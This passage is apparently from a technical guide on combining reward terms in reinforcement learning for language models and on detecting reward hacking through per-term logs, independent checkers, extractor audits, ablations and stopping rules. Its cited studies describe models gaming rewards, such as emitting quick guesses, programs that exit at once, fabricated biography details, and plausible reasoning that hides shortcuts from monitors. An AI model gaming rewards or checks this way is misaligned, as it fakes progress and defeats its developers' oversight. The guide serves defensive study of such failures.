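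Some useful terms also have to stay ungated because every correct answer satisfies them. Liu and colleagues rewarded programs that ran without errors. Any program that passes all its tests has run without errors, so gating the term would only have increased the reward for correctness. Adding the ungated term with GDPO cut the share of programs with errors on the CodeContests benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the share of tests passed barely changed. On another benchmark, TACO, it cut the share of programs with errors from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the share of tests passed fell from 48.4% to 45.1%.

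A term is worth removing if nearly all responses already satisfy it, or if a short run without it gives the same behaviour. This is often true of a format reward when the answer extractor is strict.

A gated term still needs a modest weight. In the worked example, suppose the developer is willing to lose at most one correct answer in twenty for better format and shorter responses. A quick method with 95% of the careful method's accuracy should then earn no more than the careful one, so

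$$0.95\,(1 + 2w) \le 1 + 1.3w$$

which limits $w$ to about 0.08.

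## Checking a training run and a finished model

Choosing safe weights and gates depends on estimates made before training, so a developer still has to check what the model learned. The total reward doesn't show this, because it rises whether the model is improving or gaming a term. The developer needs evidence from outside the reward, and should plan how to collect most of it before the run starts.

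### Log every term separately

The training log should record each term's raw score, before weighting, with separate averages for correct and wrong answers, because the total can stay high while one term falls. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a model learning to write biographies whose overall performance looked high even though its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96 because it had learned to fill biographies with exact dates, institutions and awards, which were often wrong.

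*Multi-Reward Hacking* reports the same pattern with other reward terms. Models guessed an answer in a few tokens to earn a brevity reward, and wrote programs that exited immediately to earn a speed reward. When a reward depended on the sign of the answer, they negated the answer. The auxiliary score climbed towards its maximum, so the total reward kept rising while correctness collapsed.

The log should also include each reward term's spread within groups, because that spread helps determine the term's effective weight. Response length, the share of truncated responses and the share of distinct two-token sequences are easy to record, even when no term rewards them.

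### Keep an accuracy measure outside the reward

The developer needs test questions that the model never trains on and a checker that isn't used for the reward. New questions alone aren't enough. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a flawed checker accepted 69.5% of answers to test questions before reinforcement learning and 99.4% afterwards, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The pattern was the same with all five random seeds. A developer who used the training checker for the final test would have reported that the model was nearly perfect.

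A gap between reward and accuracy doesn't prove gaming, though a growing gap is a stronger warning than a steady one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors and concludes that the damage depends mostly on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. In one study, lenient programming tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and the error didn't grow over 800 steps. In another, a checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", and the model finished at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker.

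Quality scores should also come from a model that was not used in the reward. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards from GPT-5. The model's chat score rose from 71.7 to 78.3 out of 100, but GPT-5 also gave that score, and responses across all the benchmarks became 37% longer. Some of the gain may come from GPT-5 giving longer answers higher scores. CALIF's quality ratings are easier to trust because the model that gave them was not used in CALIF's reward.

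### How the answer extractor changes the score

An independent accuracy measure can mislead if the extractor, the program that pulls the final answer out of a response, picks the wrong one. The experiment whose format-only run destroyed a small model's accuracy also included an audit of three extractors. For the audit, a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the final answer in each of 500 responses to GSM8K questions. On a separate set of 50 responses, its labels matched the experimenter's 48 times, and both mismatches were the experimenter's mistakes.

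In the table, precision is the share of responses the extractor marked correct that were correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that it marked correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 26.6% |
| Correct number anywhere | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 | 38.4% |
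| Number inside the answer tags | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 9.2% |

By the judge's labels, 28.0% of the responses were right. A developer could therefore report 9%, 27% or 38% for the same model.

The experimenter then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct three times, each time with a different extractor for the accuracy reward. The final test used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. A second measure used random sampling, as in training, and took the last number as the answer.

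| Extractor in the reward | Judged accuracy, greedy | Last-number accuracy, sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Last number | 32.0% | 32.5% |
| Correct number anywhere | 46.0% | 34.3% |
| Number inside the answer tags | 48.0% | 28.2% |

The model trained with the most faithful extractor scored worst under greedy decoding. A developer who looked only at the greedy scores could easily conclude that a faithful extractor makes a bad reward, but these results are too noisy to show that. Each run used a single seed and the test had only 50 questions, so the drop from 46% to 32% is seven answers, or about one and a half standard errors. With sampling, the same model beat the untrained one. The model trained on answer tags ranked first under one decoding method and last among the trained models under the other.

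The answer-tag run also shows how better formatting can look like better reasoning when the extractor reads only tagged answers. The share of all responses with a correct answer inside the tags rose from 10% to 27%, while the share with tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. Among tagged responses, accuracy rose from about 24% to 30%. If it had stayed at 24%, the extra tags alone would have raised the overall score to 21%, so about two thirds of the gain came from format.

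*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, May 2026) reports a similar effect in a larger test. A language model wrote 50 candidate reward terms. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K for 500 steps with each candidate plus three fixed terms for format and correctness, then combined the best candidates. Their main accuracy score counted only answers inside the required tags.

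When the researchers also accepted a number elsewhere in the response, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points for five reward sets with at least five added terms, but by 9.2 points, from 58.5% to 67.7%, for a set with only three. That put the smaller set about level with the best larger set, at 67.3%. It had seemed weaker almost entirely because of where the model put its answers. The researchers could not have detected this from the F1 score they used to rank rewards. They define it as $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is strict accuracy, so it always gives the same ranking as strict accuracy.

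A format change can look like the loss of a skill. Three of the Qwen3-8B models that Feng and colleagues trained with learned reward models scored 0% on GSM8K, down from 32%. They had started putting every answer in a box, ignoring the GSM8K instruction to use a different marker. They could still do mathematics, since all three improved on another benchmark that did ask for a box, one of them from 19.8% to 72.6%.

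Checkers can give different verdicts even after they have found the answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, gave four checkers correct answers in slightly different forms, and the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures in one library's default configuration. Another checker allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. An accuracy figure should therefore come with the checker's name, version and settings.

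A small hand-labelled sample makes it possible to correct for known errors. If the checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, then

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{reported accuracy} - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

The extractor that looked for the correct number anywhere accepted 57 of 360 wrong answers (an error rate of 0.158) and rejected 5 of 140 right ones (0.036). With these rates, the formula corrects the reported accuracy of 38.4% to the true 28.0%. But the rates can change during training. If the model learned to scatter numbers through its working, and the extractor began to accept 40% of wrong answers, it would report 56% even if true accuracy were still 28%. The formula would correct this only to 50% if it used the old error rates. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both rates on the model's own responses at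 the start and end of training.

### Read the highest-scoring responses

At each evaluation, the developer should sort the responses by each reward term and read the 10 or 20 highest-scoring ones. Wrong answers with high format, length or fluency scores are especially informative. Sorting brings an exploit to the top if it scores well, even when it is still too rare to appear reliably in a random sample. If 2% of responses contain an exploit, a random sample of 20 has only a one-in-three chance of including one.

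In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from a model's answers to questions about a response. Late in training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Reading the responses showed that the reasoning had become formulaic and had little to do with the task.

When a reward term has an obvious exploit, counting features of the model's responses can help detect it. The best single term in the search by Ahmadi and colleagues gave 3 points for at least three non-empty lines of reasoning, whatever they contained. The researchers checked whether the model was padding its reasoning with extra lines. It wrote an average of 6.47 lines for correct answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, and 63% of the lines in correct responses contained arithmetic, compared with 51% in wrong ones. They conclude that the model wasn't padding in the simplest way, though it might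 be doing so in subtler ways.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is a weak test. The term gave no extra reward after the third line, and the model could have padded correct and wrong responses alike. Comparing the line counts with those of a model trained only on the three fixed terms would be more informative. Another option is to delete lines and check whether the model still reaches the same answer.

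Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal a shortcut if the model writes plausible reasoning around it, a behavior that *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) calls implicit reward hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tests for this by cutting the reasoning off at several points and scoring how early the model can earn the reward. In runs on a 3-billion-parameter model, the score rose sharply once the model began to exploit a loophole, and fell during training without hacking. Efficient reasoning could also raise the score, so the test is harder to interpret when the reward includes a length term.

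### Retrain without each term

A developer can directly test whether a reward term caused a change by repeating the run without that term and keeping everything else the same. Correlated curves can't show this. A reward with four auxiliary terms needs five runs, including the full one, although short runs on a small model may be enough to find the term most likely responsible. If two terms encourage the same behaviour, removing only one may change nothing, so the developer should also try removing both.

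As a control, Ahmadi and colleagues trained on five randomly chosen reward terms along with the three fixed ones. Accuracy was 2.4%, compared with 43.8% for the fixed terms alone. One of the five was a bonus of 5 points for a correct answer after at most 30 words of reasoning. When it was the only added term, accuracy was 3.0%. They reasonably blame this bonus for the collapse, but a run with the other seven terms would have tested that. As they describe it, the bonus went only to correct answers, so limiting a very large bonus to correct answers may not make it safe.

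*Multi-Reward Hacking* trains briefly on each reward term alone before the main run and measures how far each one moves the policy. In its experiments, correctness always moved the policy least, and the terms with easy exploits moved it further. A term that quickly changes the model's behaviour when used alone is worth examining before combining it with the others.

It is easy to mistake random variation between runs for the effect of a reward term. When Ahmadi and colleagues repeated their best run with three seeds, accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 66.0%. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, 5 of 10 runs with the same judge-based reward collapsed. A developer who removes a term and gets one healthy run may therefore have been lucky.

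### Set a stopping rule in advance

An exploit can spread quickly. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) planted one while training two chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which reasoned before answering. They gave every response containing the word "absolutely" a bonus of half a standard deviation of the normal reward. The table shows the share of responses that contained the word.

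| Training step | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The thinking model exploited the fake reward sooner, although both models ended near the maximum. It had used the rewarded word less often at the start, so its initial usage doesn't explain the difference. This was one comparison on chat tasks with a learned reward model, and the result may not apply to mathematics. A developer who evaluated only every 100 steps would have missed the whole change. Adding a harmless bonus like this to a short trial run is also a good way to test whether the monitoring works.

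Without the fake reward, the non-thinking model added more bullet points, while the thinking model more often praised its own answer or ended with a question that invited another message. Tracking only length would not have revealed this difference, because both models' responses grew by about the same amount.

The number of test questions limits how sensitive a stopping rule can be. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 questions and 2.2 with 500. The ranking in Verma's 36-sample evaluation changed when he expanded it to 500. A workable rule is to test the model on 500 held-out questions every 25 steps, stop if accuracy is at least 5 points below its best value twice in a row, and return to the best checkpoint. Writing the rule in advance removes the temptation to wait for a falling score to recover.

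*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* found that stopping training early avoided a late collapse but didn't fix the weakness in the reward. Including known answers for 1% of prompts kept training stable.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that measures used to stop or regularise training come under optimisation pressure. Using a measure to choose a checkpoint applies much less pressure than adding it to the reward, but the chosen checkpoint's score will still tend to be slightly too high. Final accuracy should therefore be measured on questions that weren't used for any selection. Ahmadi and colleagues used the same 1,319 questions to select reward terms and to report results. Picking the highest-scoring of 50 equally good candidates would add only about 3 points, so reusing the questions can't explain most of their gain from 43.8% to 66.0%.

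### Symptoms and likely causes

The same symptom can have several causes, so the table suggests a first check for each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward rises while accuracy falls | Wrong answers earn an auxiliary term, or the checker accepts them | Plot each term separately and rescore with a second checker |
| Accuracy reward stays at zero | Problems are too hard, or the extractor misses the answers | Read responses that the extractor rejected |
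| Format is perfect but accuracy is near zero | Format decides the update when every answer is wrong | Count groups with no correct answer |
| Length collapses | The length penalty is too strong, or short wrong answers earn a bonus | Compare accuracy on easy and hard questions |
| Length suddenly grows | Text after the answer, padding, or a likelihood score that rewards repetition | Read the ends of the longest responses |
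| Repeated phrases grow | A likelihood bonus has no upper limit | Track the share of distinct two-token sequences |
| One term improves and the rest stall | That term has the largest spread within groups | Compare spreads after weighting |
| Accuracy vanishes on one benchmark only | The model changed its answer format | Rescore with a flexible extractor |
| Correct responses stay long and full of rechecking | The checker rejects some correct answers | Label a sample of rejected answers by hand |
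| Models change rank on a second test | Too few questions, or different decoding settings | Repeat with more questions and identical settings |

*MiroMind-M1* (2025) links long responses to checkers that reject correct answers, arguing that penalising correct answers teaches a model to reason inefficiently. Its developers built a more accurate mathematics checker, and their 32-billion-parameter model wrote shorter responses than a comparable one. The two models also differed in other ways, so the checker may explain only part of the difference in length.

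### A worked decision

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer adds a bonus for short responses, whether or not they are correct, and is willing to lose up to 3 points of accuracy. The developer also trains a control model without the bonus and tests both models on 500 held-out questions. A judge not used in the reward rates quality from 1 to 10.

| | Before training | Control | With length bonus |
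|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| Correct format | 88% | 97% | 99% |
| Average tokens | 5,200 | 4,900 | 2,700 |
| Quality | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.3 |

Compared with the control, the bonus lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and quality by 0.7 points, and reduced tokens by 45%. The accuracy loss is within the developer's limit, so the bonus looks acceptable on these averages. It looks almost harmless when compared with the original model, because accuracy rose and length nearly halved.

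The case is doubtful for two reasons. If 42 questions were answered correctly only with the control and 30 only with the bonus, the difference of 12 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{42 + 30} \approx 8.5$, so the true loss could be close to zero or well over 3 points. The lower quality score also suggests that the responses have lost something useful.

Splitting the questions by difficulty would help settle it. The developer gives the control 16 fresh attempts at each question and sorts the questions by how often it succeeds. Sorting by the original answers instead would let lucky or unlucky results affect which group a question falls into.

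| Control's success rate | Questions | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, bonus | Tokens, control | Tokens, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 75% | 300 | 95% | 96% | 3,500 | 3,300 |
| 25 to 75% | 100 | 50% | 35% | 6,500 | 2,100 |
| Below 25% | 100 | 5% | 5% | 7,500 | 1,500 |

About 95% of the saved tokens came from questions that the control can't reliably solve. Shorter attempts at the hardest questions may be fine, since those nearly always fail. The problem is the middle group, where accuracy fell by 15 percentage points and the model now writes less than it does on easy questions.

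The developer then reads 50 of the bonus model's responses from the middle group. If most of them state an answer with little or no working, the model has gamed the bonus, and the developer should restrict the bonus to correct answers or remove it. If they contain complete but shorter solutions with more mistakes, the bonus did shorten the reasoning, though the developer might not accept the lower accuracy on these questions. The bonus would have been harmless if accuracy in the middle group had stayed near 50% over repeated attempts and quality had stayed near 7.0.
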